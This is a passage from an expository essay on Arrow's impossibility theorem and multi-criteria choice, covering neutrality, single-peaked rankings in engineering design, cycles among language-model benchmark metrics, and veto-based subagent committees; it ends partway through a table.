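Neutrality can cause trouble even for an agent that makes only one decision. In 1976 Robert Parks and, independently, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng proved versions of Arrow's theorem for a single profile, with neutrality in place of independence. They were arguing against the approach of the economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, who wanted to derive society's ranking from people's actual preferences. Ian Little's 1952 objection to Arrow had seemed to support that approach. Little wrote that if tastes changed, there might be a new social ranking, but nobody need require it to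 resemble the old one in any particular way.

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Feldman and Serrano, 2008) gives two simple single-profile versions of the theorem, one for exactly two people and one for two or more. The teacher's case shows how such a result can arise with two criteria. Both values put the lower mark above the hearing, so by unanimity the overall ranking does too. Kindness puts the rewrite first and justice puts it last, so neutrality requires the rewrite to beat both other options, lose to both or tie with both. It can't tie with both, because the lower mark and the hearing would then be level. If it beats both, the teacher has to adopt the whole ranking by kindness, and if it loses to both, the whole ranking by justice.

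Not every disagreement has this effect. If kindness ranks the three responses as before and there are no ties, justice can rank them in six ways. Two of these force the teacher to follow one value, one agrees with kindness completely, and the other three allow a compromise. For example, if justice ranked the lower mark first, the rewrite second and the hearing last, the teacher could rank the lower mark and the rewrite equally, with the hearing below both.

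Neutrality doesn't restrict the job seeker's original cycle. In each comparison, a different two of the three criteria favour the winner, so no two pairs of offers have the same pattern of support. All 13 rankings of the offers remain possible, including the ten that match none of the criteria.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of what neutrality requires. Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and someone proposes taking a little from Peter to give to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. If Peter were poor and Paul rich, Paul would still favour the transfer and Peter would still oppose it. Neutrality therefore allows the first transfer to count as an improvement only if the second does too. Samuelson ridiculed neutrality with a similar example about redistributing chocolate, writing that one need not be "a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement".

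Adding equality as a criterion partly answers this objection. Equality favours the first transfer and opposes the second, so the two no longer have the same pattern of support. But adding criteria doesn't help when the problem is how much is at stake. The teacher might well want to rank the lower mark first, the rewrite second and the hearing last. A rewrite is only a little kinder than a lower mark, so justice should outweigh kindness in that comparison, but it is far kinder than a hearing, so kindness should prevail in that one. Neutrality rules out this ranking because it requires the same value to prevail in both comparisons.

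According to Binder, Hurley argued that the conditions needed for single-profile theorems violate supervenience in much the same way as Arrow's do. Neutrality seems compatible with supervenience, though it is much stronger. Supervenience requires the same verdict on two pairs of options if they are alike in every respect, while neutrality requires it whenever the values rank them alike, so a person can accept supervenience without accepting neutrality. The assumption of variety is more open to Hurley's objection. Single-profile theorems need options with enough different patterns of support, and we can't just assume that such options exist if the facts fix how the values rank each option.

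### How much variety is enough?

Morreau calls a set of profiles rich if every way the criteria could rank three options occurs in some profile, though not necessarily with the same three options each time. He proves that, with finitely many criteria and a rich set of profiles, any neutral rule that respects unanimity and always gives a complete and transitive ranking has a dictator. The proof resembles that of Arrow's theorem, except that it can use neutrality to apply a verdict on one pair of options to another pair.

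Toy Science contains a rich set of profiles with 12 theories in four groups of three. In the first group, all three theories are equally simple. In the second, no two are. In the third, two theories tie as the simplest, and in the fourth, two tie as the most complex. Within each group, different data can produce any of the 13 possible rankings by fit. Morreau needs only 52 profiles, and the ranking by simplicity is the same in all of them. A fixed criterion therefore doesn't protect an agent that applies one neutral rule to sufficiently varied options.

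A single profile needs at least 15 options to be rich. Three criteria can rank three options in 2,197 ways, but 14 options can fill three places in only 14 × 13 × 12 = 2,184 ways. One criterion can still prevail with less variety, as it did with the teacher's three responses.

Whether these results matter depends on whether an agent should be neutral. Morreau sees no reason why fit and simplicity should have the same relative importance in ecology as in physics. But he thinks part of having a principled procedure is treating sufficiently similar choices within one field alike. The teacher might therefore separate minor plagiarism from serious plagiarism and be neutral only within each category. If the serious cases include every pattern of support, one value must prevail in all of them, but the other could prevail in minor cases. Narrower categories have less variety within them, which leaves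 more room for compromise, but they also make the policy less useful for deciding new cases.

### When only one ranking is fixed

The ranking by simplicity may be fixed while the ranking by accuracy depends on the data. In 2015 Okasha didn't know whether Arrow's other conditions were compatible in this case. Nguyen (2019) points out in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference* that they are compatible, which follows from a theorem Sakai and Shimoji published in 2006.

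Suppose simplicity ranks three theories in the order A, B, C. A rule could always put A first, as simplicity does, and let accuracy decide between B and C. This rule would always give a transitive ranking, respect unanimity and satisfy independence. Neither criterion would be a dictator, because accuracy could put C above B but could never put anything above A.

With more theories, more criteria can decide some of the comparisons. If simplicity ranks five theories without ties, a rule can put the simplest first, let accuracy order the next two and let scope order the last two. In Sen's result about default rules, letting criteria decide separate pairs led to a cycle, but here simplicity prevents one by always ranking the first pair above the second. Nguyen shows that with *n* criteria, 2*n* − 1 options are enough for each criterion to decide at least one comparison.

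But Nguyen also proves that such rules concentrate power. A criterion settles a comparison if its ranking of the two options prevails in every possible profile. Nguyen assumes that one criterion's ranking is fixed, the others can vary freely, none of them has ties, and the rule satisfies unanimity and independence and gives complete and transitive results. Under these assumptions, if the fixed criterion settles none of the comparisons among any three options, some other criterion settles all three. So there can be no dictator unless the fixed criterion settles at least one comparison.

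The proof is short when there are only two criteria. Suppose simplicity ranks the theories A, B, C but doesn't settle A against C. By independence, C must then finish at least level with A whenever accuracy favours C over A. If accuracy ranks the theories B, C, A, both criteria favour B over C, so B finishes above C and therefore above A. If accuracy ranks them C, A, B, both favour A over B, so C finishes above B. If accuracy ranks them C, B, A, then by independence C still finishes above B and B above A, so C finishes above A and accuracy has settled all three comparisons.

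If simplicity does settle A against C, it must also settle another comparison. Otherwise, when accuracy ranked C first, B second and A third, C would rank at least as high as B overall, and B at least as high as A, so C couldn't rank below A. Only six rules are therefore possible. The table shows which criterion prevails when the two disagree.

| A against B | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|
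| Simplicity | Simplicity | Simplicity |
| Accuracy | Simplicity | Simplicity |
| Tie | Simplicity | Simplicity |
| Simplicity | Accuracy | Simplicity |
| Simplicity | Tie | Simplicity |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | Accuracy |

The first and last rules each have a dictator. In the other four, simplicity settles two of the three comparisons, and accuracy settles at most one. These four rules satisfy Arrow's condition against dictatorship, but they divide influence unevenly.

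Nguyen sees no obvious reason to give one person this much power just because that person's preferences are fixed, but finds such rules more reasonable for ranking scientific theories. A scientist who cares most about accuracy could use simplicity to put needlessly complicated theories in a lower group, then rank the theories within each group by accuracy. This would help the scientist avoid a theory that merely fits the errors in the data. But any theory in the upper group, however badly it fits the data, would rank above every theory in the lower group. If the upper group contained only straight lines, the scientist would choose a line even when the data lay almost exactly on a curve.

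The theorem also applies to people with one unshakeable commitment. Nguyen mentions religious preferences so central to someone's outlook that they would be a different person without them. If that person's other desires can vary freely and the person accepts Arrow's remaining conditions, then either one of those desires must settle every comparison or the commitment must settle some comparisons regardless of the other desires.

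### Repairing a preference once

Arrow's theorem doesn't constrain an agent that has one set of fully described options, knows how each criterion ranks them, and doesn't need to treat other decisions the same way. A job seeker with three actual offers may be in this position. The scores out of 10 for pay, interest and location ranked the offers B, A, C, which differs from the ranking on each of the three criteria. The job seeker could reach the same ranking without a scoring system, by judging that B's more interesting work outweighs A's higher pay and better location. The job seeker wouldn't need a rule for other profiles.

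It may be harder to justify such a judgment to other people. The economist Serge Kolm argued that justifying a collective choice requires asking what the same procedure would have chosen if people's preferences had been different. If an agent's criteria are fixed, there may be no other profile of the same options to consider, but there are similar decisions. If the teacher lets one student rewrite an essay and lowers another's mark, the second student can ask what difference between the cases explains this. By supervenience, there must be a difference. The teacher might reply that the second student copied far more, a fact that the two rankings leave out. A teacher who insists that only the rankings by kindness and justice may count has accepted neutrality, and if the cases are varied enough, one of those values will have to prevail in all of them.

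## Ranking engineering designs and AI models on several measures

Arrow's conditions can also be compatible when the criteria's rankings vary, as long as the rankings all fit a common pattern. Scott and Antonsson (1999) argue in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* that the theorem has "only indirect application" to engineering. One of their reasons, which Gaertner quotes, is that nearly every engineering requirement takes one of three forms: less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. They say preferences for such requirements are commonly single-peaked.

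Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each criterion ranks one option highest and, on each side of it, ranks options lower the further away they are. For example, a designer choosing a laptop screen could place the options in order of size, from small to medium to large.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portability | Small | Medium | Large |
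| Readability | Large | Medium | Small |
| Typing comfort | Medium | Large | Small |

These rankings are single-peaked on a line from small to large. Each criterion ranks a different screen first, but none ranks the medium one last. With three options and no ties, rankings are single-peaked if the middle option is never ranked last, and this prevents a majority cycle if the number of criteria is odd.

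To see why, suppose a majority of criteria rank the small screen above the medium one. None of these criteria puts the medium screen last, so they all put the large screen last, and the majority result is small, medium, large. By the same reasoning, if a majority rank the large screen above the medium one, the result is large, medium, small. Otherwise the medium screen beats both of the others. None of these outcomes is a cycle. The argument extends to longer lists because any three options from a line also form a line, and a complete preference is transitive if it is transitive on every three options.

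The economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948. It also identifies the winner, which is the middle point when the criteria's top-ranked points are put in order along the line. That point wins because more than half the criteria rank it above anything to its left, and more than half rank it above anything to its right. Here the middle point is typing comfort's top choice, but for another product it could be portability's, so no criterion has to be a dictator.

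With an even number of criteria, single-peaked rankings don't guarantee that pairwise majority is transitive, because there can be ties. When only interest and location counted, for example, the rankings of the job offers were single-peaked with C in the middle, but pairwise majority wasn't transitive.

### Each criterion on its own scale

Scott and Antonsson's three forms describe each criterion on its own scale, such as kilograms for weight, but Black's result requires all the criteria to be single-peaked on the same line. Gaertner gives a counterexample with four designs, judged by weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost.

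| Design | Power (bhp) | Weight (kg) | Power to weight (bhp per tonne) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 6,300 |
| B | 330 | 1,050 | 314 | 6,600 |
| C | 350 | 1,100 | 318 | 7,000 |
| D | 400 | 1,300 | 308 | 6,200 |

Lower weight, a higher ratio and lower cost are better, so every criterion has one of the three forms. From best to worst, the designs rank A, B, C, D on weight; C, B, D, A on ratio; and D, A, B, C on cost. A beats B on weight and cost, B beats D on weight and ratio, and D beats A on ratio and cost.

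When the designs are ordered from least to most powerful, the rankings by weight and by ratio are single-peaked. The ranking by cost is not, because the most powerful design is the cheapest and the next most powerful is the most expensive. No other order makes every ranking single-peaked, since each of A, B and D comes last among those three on one criterion. If D cost 7,500, the ranking by cost would match the ranking by weight, and A would win.

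Scott and Antonsson also point out that designs have to meet constraints, such as safety regulations. Gaertner doubts that constraints give the rankings the structure they need. In this example, a weight limit of 1,200 kg would remove the cycle by excluding D, leaving the ranking A, B, C, but a budget of 6,800 would exclude C and leave the cycle among A, B and D.

### Does the theorem apply to engineering?

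According to Gaertner, Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that choosing by several criteria has the same structure as choosing by several voters, so engineers could learn from the solutions that voting theorists have studied. Franssen accepted one difference, that voters normally count equally while criteria seldom do.

Gaertner replies that a designer can count an important criterion more than once, but this doesn't help much with the cycle above. Two of the three criteria support each comparison in the cycle, so it remains under any weights that give each criterion less than half of the total. For example, if weight and cost count twice and the ratio once, A beats B by 4 to 1, B beats D by 3 to 2, and D beats A by 3 to 2. Giving one criterion more than half of the total would end the cycle, but it would also make that criterion a dictator.

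In *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering* (2013), Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer trace part of the dispute to two different problems. Hazelrigg, who brought Arrow's theorem into the field in 1996, wanted to combine the preferences of different customers, while Scott and Antonsson wanted to combine a design's performances on different criteria. Jacobs and colleagues restate the theorem for performances, replacing non-dictatorship with "non-dominance", and side with Franssen. They expect single-peaked cases to be exceptional because most design decisions involve trade-offs. But trade-offs alone don't rule out single-peakedness, as the laptop screen example shows.

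Their own example concerns three designs for a chemical process.

| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Safety | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Controllability | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Revenues | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 11 |

A wins on this five-point scale. If the team instead gives three points to the best design on each criterion, two to the next and one to the worst, B wins with 9 points to A's 8 and C's 7. Jacobs and colleagues attribute this reversal to a violation of independence, because a five-point ranking leaves room for two more designs that the table doesn't show. Their explanation works if the points represent places in a ranking of five designs. But Jacobs and colleagues also label the points from "inadequate" to "excellent". If the points are grades, the reversal occurs because converting them to ranks discards the information that B's safety is inadequate and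 A's is excellent. If the grades are comparable, an engineer has good reason to keep that information and choose A.

The designer Stuart Pugh devised a method in which a team compares each concept with a reference design on every criterion. Franssen thought Arrow's theorem applied to the method because it aims at an overall judgment. Jacobs and colleagues reply that Pugh told designers to use the scores only for guidance and never to add them up. This avoids the theorem, which applies only to fixed rules, but the team must still reach the overall judgment in some other way.

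Many designers compare every pair of options in a chart, give a point to the winner of each comparison, and add up the points. Dym, Wood and Scott (2002) show in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs* that these charts give the same results as the Borda count, so the charts violate independence too.

Dym and colleagues accept that losing independence has "devastating" consequences in theory, but doubt that it does in practice. Gaertner quotes their observation that rankings made this way often produce good designs. That is a reason to keep using the charts, but a designer can't infer from it how often an extra option would have changed the choice.

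*Do design decisions depend on "dictators"?* recounts that some researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion, that design decisions require a single "dictator". That dictator is a person, however, and Scott and Antonsson note that a manager with ultimate responsibility still considers several criteria, so the person in charge still has to combine them. They reject dictatorship by a criterion as "not a rational solution". A constraint such as a stress limit doesn't make one criterion a dictator. No advantage in cost makes up for a part that breaks, but the limit only separates the designs that pass from those that fail, and the other criteria rank the ones that pass.

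### A cycle among language models

In *Beyond Arrow*, Polina Gordienko and colleagues tested how often real measurements have the structure that Scott and Antonsson expected. They used data from HELM, a public framework for evaluating language models. The data cover 23 models from 2023 and early 2024, tested on the 57 subjects of the MMLU test, and 22 of the models have results for every subject. HELM records each model's accuracy, the time it takes and the length of its answers. Each metric ranks the models, as pay, interest and location ranked the jobs.

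In formal logic, three models had these scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model comes last on one metric, so no ordering of the models along a line makes all three rankings single-peaked.

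The rankings leave out the size of the differences between scores. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are 0.17 bytes shorter on average, although GPT-4 answers 65% of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 only 40%. Few users would weigh these three differences equally.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched every combination of three out of six metrics and ignored very small differences in scores. Twenty-two models form 1,540 groups of three, and six metrics form 20, so each subject offered about 30,000 chances to find a cycle. With so many chances, finding a cycle in most subjects doesn't show how likely a particular comparison is to produce one.

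They also tested average rank, which gives the same order as the Borda count. For each subject, they took the 15 most accurate models, ranked them by their average place on accuracy, time and length, and then added another model. In 44 subjects, this reversed the order of at least two of the original 15. In world history, for example, the added model was Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Opus's rank on time by one place but didn't change GPT-3.5's. Opus fell from third place overall to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

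This is some evidence against Dym and colleagues' hope that violations of independence seldom matter in practice. But 15 models form 105 pairs, and a reversal in any one of them counted. Reversals would less often affect someone who only wants to know which model is best.

### Three patterns that prevent cycles

Gordienko and colleagues then looked for single-peakedness and two other patterns that guarantee a transitive majority.

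The second pattern is group separability. It requires that every set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other. The metrics may disagree about which group is better. With three models, one model forms a group by itself, so every metric ranks it above both of the others or below both. A majority must then do the same, so there can be no cycle. As with single-peakedness, the guarantee requires an odd number of metrics.

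The third pattern is near-agreement, in which any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently. This must be the same pair for all the metrics. If one metric differed from a third only on A and B, and another differed from the third only on C and D, the first two would differ from each other on both pairs. The majority ranking therefore matches each metric's ranking, except that one pair of neighbouring models may be swapped or tied. This also holds for an even number of metrics.

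The tests paired each of 83 sets of three to nine models with each of 42 sets of three to six metrics, for a total of 3,486 combinations. In 1,426 of these, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. Group separability held in all 57 subjects in 1,208 combinations, and near-agreement did in 461. At least one of these three conditions held in all 57 subjects in 1,620 combinations.

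Black's guarantee doesn't cover 451 of the 1,426 single-peaked combinations, because they have four or six metrics. The number of single-peaked combinations depends on how ties are broken. Gordienko and colleagues put tied models in alphabetical order. When they broke ties at random instead, the share of combinations that were single-peaked in every subject fell from 41% to an average of 30%.

For comparison, they calculated how often random rankings would have the same structure. With three models and three metrics, 168 of the 216 possible profiles, or 78%, are single-peaked. In the other 48, each metric ranks a different model last, though most of those profiles don't produce a cycle. In the HELM data, 93% of the profiles were single-peaked. Over all the combinations, the rankings for individual subjects were single-peaked 69% of the time, compared with 35% for random rankings. Pairwise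 majority was transitive 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings.

### Agreement from counting the same thing twice

Much of this structure comes from the choice of metrics. The main tests used six. Four measured accuracy and differed only in how much extra text or formatting variation they allowed. The other two were time and length, which Gordienko and colleagues call efficiency metrics. The results for sets of three metrics show how much this choice matters.

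| Metrics | Single-peaked | Transitive majority |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82% | 99.9% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 40% | 81% |

Only the last row has three clearly different criteria. Random rankings of the same sets of models would be single-peaked 46% of the time, more often than the real rankings, and would give a transitive majority about as often as the real ones do. Ranking by accuracy, time and length therefore seems no better at avoiding cycles than ranking at random.

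In the middle row, the majority is nearly always transitive because two metrics that measure almost the same thing outvote the third. If the two accuracy metrics always agreed, the result would be the ranking by accuracy, and efficiency would have no influence. Each accuracy metric would then be a dictator in Arrow's sense, like the friend who always echoed one of the job seeker's other criteria. Gordienko and colleagues prove that pairwise majority has no dictator when the rankings are single-peaked, but their proof uses a profile in which one metric disagrees with all the others, and such a profile may never occur when two metrics are nearly the same.

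Rankings can fit one of the patterns even when the metrics disagree about which model is best. Gordienko and colleagues compared models on accuracy, time and length, and found 760 cases in which each metric ranked a different model first. At least one pattern held in 256 of them, about a third. One case involved questions about human ageing.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
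|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

The June version of GPT-4 never comes last, so the rankings are single-peaked with that model in the middle. This guarantees a consistent combined ranking, though not necessarily a sensible one. The June version comes first, GPT-3.5 second and the November version third, which is the same as the ranking by length, the least important of the three measures for most purposes. GPT-3.5 ranks above the November version because it is slightly faster and its output is about a hundredth of a byte shorter, although it gets many more questions wrong.

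### When none of the patterns holds

The three patterns are sufficient but not necessary, so Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking the majority result directly if none of them holds. They did this for the HELM data and for PMLB and OpenML, two collections of tests of other machine-learning programs.

| Data | Metrics | At least one pattern | Transitive majority | One option beats all others |
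|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Accuracy, time, length | 3,081 of 4,731 | 3,825 | 3,965 |
| PMLB | Accuracy, two kinds of robustness | 17 of 63 | 51 | 60 |
| OpenML | Accuracy, training time, test time | 4 of 80 | 40 | 61 |

None of the 80 OpenML cases was single-peaked, but half still had a transitive majority and three quarters had a clear winner. An agent that only has to choose one option may therefore avoid the problem of cyclic preferences even when it can't produce a full ranking.

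If no option beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues suggest taking the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, then choosing from that group by whatever matters most for the application. If accuracy matters most, this method selects GPT-4 from the formal logic cycle. But if Qwen1.5 were removed, GPT-3.5 would beat GPT-4 by two metrics to one. Accuracy decides the choice only when there is a cycle, just as the job seeker used pay only to break cycles. Still, the choice between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 depends on whether a third model is available.

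Even a clear winner can depend on which test questions are used. In the 3,825 HELM cases with a transitive majority, Gordienko and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test questions and recalculated all three metrics. The original winner still beat every other model in 87% of samples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76%.

### Diversity against stability

*Beyond Arrow* is partly a response to Zhang and Hardt's *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), which emphasised Arrow's impossibility result. Zhang and Hardt treat the tasks in a benchmark as voters and the models as candidates. They apply Arrow's theorem to benchmarks that combine only each task's ranking of the models, rather than numerical scores.

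Zhang and Hardt measure a benchmark's diversity by how much model rankings differ across its tasks, and its sensitivity by how much irrelevant changes affect the overall ranking. *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), a software package for making these measurements, gives adding weak models as an example of an irrelevant change. In seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, Zhang and Hardt found that the more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive.

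If every task ranks the models in the same order, adding a weak model can't reverse any pair's order by average rank. If the tasks disagree, the new model may come between two others on some tasks but not on others, as Llama 2 did on time, and this can reverse the pair. Making the tasks more alike would defeat the purpose of having many, because a single task misses some of what people care about.

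Gordienko and colleagues show that the impossibility doesn't apply to every set of rankings, but their results also fit the trade-off. All three patterns were more common when the metrics' rankings agreed more closely, and less common when the metrics included time or length. Benchmark designers can therefore make a consistent ranking more likely by choosing similar metrics, but their benchmarks will then measure fewer different things.

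### Single-peaked within each dimension

A benchmark also has to combine the rankings from its different subjects. Gordienko and colleagues rank the models within each subject, then select the most central of the 57 rankings, which generalises the median. A theorem by the philosopher Christian List helps explain why single-peakedness within each subject doesn't make it easy to combine the rankings across subjects.

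In *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, List considers people who rank options separately on several dimensions. They might, for example, rank industrial policies by economic growth, employment and sustainability. The political theorist David Miller had argued that separating the dimensions would make collective decisions easier. People who rank the policies differently on growth may still agree on how to arrange them along a line from one kind of policy to another, with a different line for employment.

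List proves that one dimension must dominate even if everyone's rankings are single-peaked within each dimension. Whenever everyone ranks A above B on the dominant dimension, A ranks above B in the result, whatever their rankings on the others. The theorem assumes at least three options and at least two dimensions. It covers every rule that satisfies unanimity and independence and gives a complete and transitive ranking for every profile that is single-peaked within each dimension.

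The proof begins with profiles in which everyone has the same ranking by growth, the same ranking by employment, and so on. Identical rankings are single-peaked, so these profiles allow every combination of one ranking per dimension. Each dimension can therefore be treated as a single voter with an unrestricted domain, and by Arrow's theorem one of them, say growth, is a dictator in these profiles. By independence, growth also prevails on any pair about which everyone agrees within each dimension.

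The second step extends this to cases in which people disagree on the other dimensions. Suppose everyone ranks A above B by growth. By independence, only the rankings of A and B matter, so we can place a third option, C, between A and B in every ranking by growth and above both in every other ranking. All these rankings are single-peaked with C between A and B on the line. People agree within each dimension on how A and C compare, and growth ranks A above C, so by the first step the result ranks A above C. Every ranking puts C above B, so by unanimity the result ranks C above B. A therefore ranks above B.

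A group can let one criterion, such as growth, dominate without making any individual a dictator. It could take a majority vote on growth, use employment to break ties, and then use sustainability to break any that remain. List calls this a lexicographic hierarchy of dimensions.

In a benchmark, the subjects correspond to List's dimensions and the metrics to the people. If every combination of single-peaked rankings could occur, any rule that satisfied List's conditions would make one subject dominant. Choosing the most central ranking treats the subjects alike, so none is dominant. This rule also respects unanimity, because the most central ranking is always one of the 57. It must therefore violate independence in general.

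The theorem also applies to one person whose criteria fall into families. An engineer might have three measures of a car's performance and three of its cost, with each family's measures single-peaked on their own line. Under the same conditions, one family must prevail whenever all its measures agree. This is weaker than dictatorship by one criterion, because the measures within that family can still outvote one another.

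Putting all the rankings on one line would avoid the result, but List doubts that this is realistic, because people usually separate the dimensions when their overall preferences don't fit one line. A group can sometimes split a decision into parts and settle each on its own dimension, but an engineer can't choose a car's weight from one design and its cost from another. A hierarchy may be reasonable if everyone agrees which dimension matters most, but List cites a study of elections suggesting that parties often compete over which dimension matters most.

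An agent can also repair its cycles without letting one criterion dominate if it has suitably comparable numbers. In List's setting, the numbers must be comparable both between people on the same dimension and between dimensions for the same person. Similarly, even if the engineer had a common scale for the three measures of cost, they would still need some way of comparing cost with performance.

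## Sub-agents with vetoes, and agents that mix their options

An engineer who can't compare cost with performance could leave some designs unranked. An agent can do this systematically by treating each criterion as a sub-agent with a veto. John Wentworth proposed this idea in an online essay about the world's financial markets. He concluded that a market doesn't maximise a utility function and behaves more like a committee that changes course only if no member objects. He suggested that other agents may work the same way.

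Suppose the job seeker is such a committee, with pay and interest as its members. Pay ranks the offers A, B, C and interest ranks them B, C, A. If the job seeker has C, both members agree to exchange it for B. At least one member objects to any other exchange, so a job seeker who has A or B keeps it. The committee prefers B to C and has no preference between A and either of the others.

These preferences are incomplete but not cyclic. Whenever the committee accepts a swap, at least one member gains and none loses, so no series of swaps can lead back to a job it has given up. The dean who charged $20 for each swap could collect at most $20 from this job seeker.

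A gap is different from a tie. If A and B were tied, one extra dollar of pay for A would make the job seeker leave B for A. With a gap, the job seeker stays with B, because the sub-agent that cares about interesting work still vetoes the switch.

If location joins the committee with its ranking C, A, B, every exchange has at least one member who objects to it. The job seeker then keeps whichever job they started with, and the committee can't help someone who has no job yet choose one.

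### Who holds a veto?

The committee gives up completeness and keeps Arrow's other conditions. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, shows what form every such rule must take. The theorem assumes at least three options and finitely many criteria, each of which ranks the options completely and transitively. The rule must satisfy unrestricted domain, unanimity and independence, and the rankings it produces must be transitive but may be incomplete.

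Under these conditions, exactly one group of criteria forms an oligarchy, which is a dictator if it has only one member. If all members rank A above B, so does the result, however the other criteria rank them. If one member ranks A above B, the result can't rank B at least as high as A. If two members rank A and B in opposite orders, the result therefore leaves them unranked. Criteria outside the group have no veto, and can affect a comparison only when at least one member is indifferent.

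To see why, suppose pay and interest together decide every comparison on which they agree, but neither decides every comparison alone. Pay ranks A above B, and interest ranks B above A. By independence, the position of C can't affect how the result ranks A and B, so let pay rank the offers A, C, B and interest rank them B, A, C, while every other criterion puts C first. Pay and interest both rank A above C, so the result does too. If the result ranked B at least as high as A, it would also rank B above C, with only interest in favour. As in the proof of Arrow's theorem, interest would then decide every comparison alone, which contradicts the assumption. So the result can't rank B at least as high as A, and by the same reasoning it can't rank A at least as high as B.

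The philosopher Allan Gibbard had found a similar result in 1969–70, which he published in 2014 as *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*. He was responding to Frederic Schick, who had proposed that ties need not be transitive. Gibbard kept completeness and required only strict preferences to be transitive.

| Requirement on the result | Who prevails | If two members disagree |
|---|---|---|
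| Complete and transitive (Arrow) | A dictator | There is only one member |
| Complete, with transitive strict preferences (Gibbard) | An oligarchy | The options tie |
| Transitive, possibly incomplete (Weymark) | An oligarchy | The options are unranked |

If no criterion has ties, the two kinds of result in the last two rows leave the same options unbeaten. For example, if pay and interest form the oligarchy, both exclude C and leave the job seeker to choose between A and B.

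Weymark also considers a stronger form of unanimity, like Doyle and Wellman's, under which the agent prefers A to B if at least one criterion does and no other criterion objects. A rule that satisfies this condition and treats all criteria alike must rank A at least as high as B exactly when every criterion does. This is the rule Wentworth's committee follows, and it gives every criterion a veto.

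Giving more criteria a veto leaves more pairs of options unranked. If the criteria ranked the options at random, without ties, two criteria with vetoes would agree on half of all pairs, three on a quarter, and ten on only one pair in 512. A small oligarchy would leave fewer pairs unranked, but it could ignore all the criteria outside it. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, quote Gibbard's view that such an oligarchy is "a terrible way to govern a large group".

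Duddy and Piggins suggest a softer veto. Their rule gives a degree to which A is better than B, equal to the share of criteria that prefer A. If one criterion in a hundred doesn't prefer A, the degree falls from 100% to 99%, whereas a full veto would block the comparison. Whether the rule counts as consistent depends on how transitivity is defined for degrees, and under some definitions the full veto returns. The job seeker would still need a way to choose, because every preference in the original cycle holds to a degree of two thirds.

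### Sub-agents with gaps of their own

A sub-agent may be unable to rank all the options. Pini, Rossi and colleagues allow for this in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*. They call a sub-agent a weak dictator if, whenever it ranks A above B, the combined ranking either agrees or leaves the two unranked. A weak dictator may have little influence. For example, if a rule never ranked any options, every sub-agent would be a weak dictator, but their preferences would have no effect.

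The theorem assumes at least two members, at least three options, unanimity and independence. The members' rankings and the combined ranking must be transitive but may be incomplete. In the combined ranking, either all the options that nothing beats must tie with one another, or all the options that beat nothing must tie with one another. Under these conditions, at least one member is a weak dictator.

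In *Aggregating preferences cannot be fair*, an earlier version of this work, Rossi, Venable and Walsh ask why one objector should block a preference that 99 others share. A cleverer rule might overrule the objector and make up for it on other comparisons. But their theorem shows that under any rule meeting its conditions, at least one member is never overruled.

If all the members have complete rankings, the condition on the top and bottom of the result prevents them from sharing the veto. Suppose two members hold vetoes and rank the options in opposite orders. They then leave every option unranked, so neither the top nor the bottom consists of tied options, and the condition fails. By Weymark's theorem, a rule that meets the condition must therefore have an oligarchy of one, which is a dictator in the full sense. Wentworth's committee can share the veto only because it sometimes leaves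 every option unranked, with no clear first or last place.

Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, find the same two outcomes beyond preferences, in rules that combine directed graphs. These graphs can represent rankings, the relative plausibility of conclusions or groupings of data. Under one set of conditions, the combined graph must contain exactly the links that all members of some group accept, and under slightly stronger conditions that group has only one member.

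### Do the members gain by trading their vetoes?

Wentworth later changed his mind about the committee. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that its members would gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes, and would keep making such agreements until the agent acted on a single utility function. Their example is two people sharing a pizza, who both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about how anchovies compare with either. Similarly, B ranks above C on both pay and interest, but the two criteria rank A differently relative to each.

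Suppose there is a 20% chance that the job seeker starts with C and can exchange it for A, and an 80% chance that they start with A and can exchange it for B. The sub-agent for interest vetoes exchanging C for A, and the sub-agent for pay vetoes exchanging A for B. Suppose they then agree that the interest sub-agent will always give up its veto, and that the pay sub-agent will give up its veto with a probability of 25%.

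| | Ends with A | Ends with B | Ends with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| With both vetoes | 80% | 0% | 20% |
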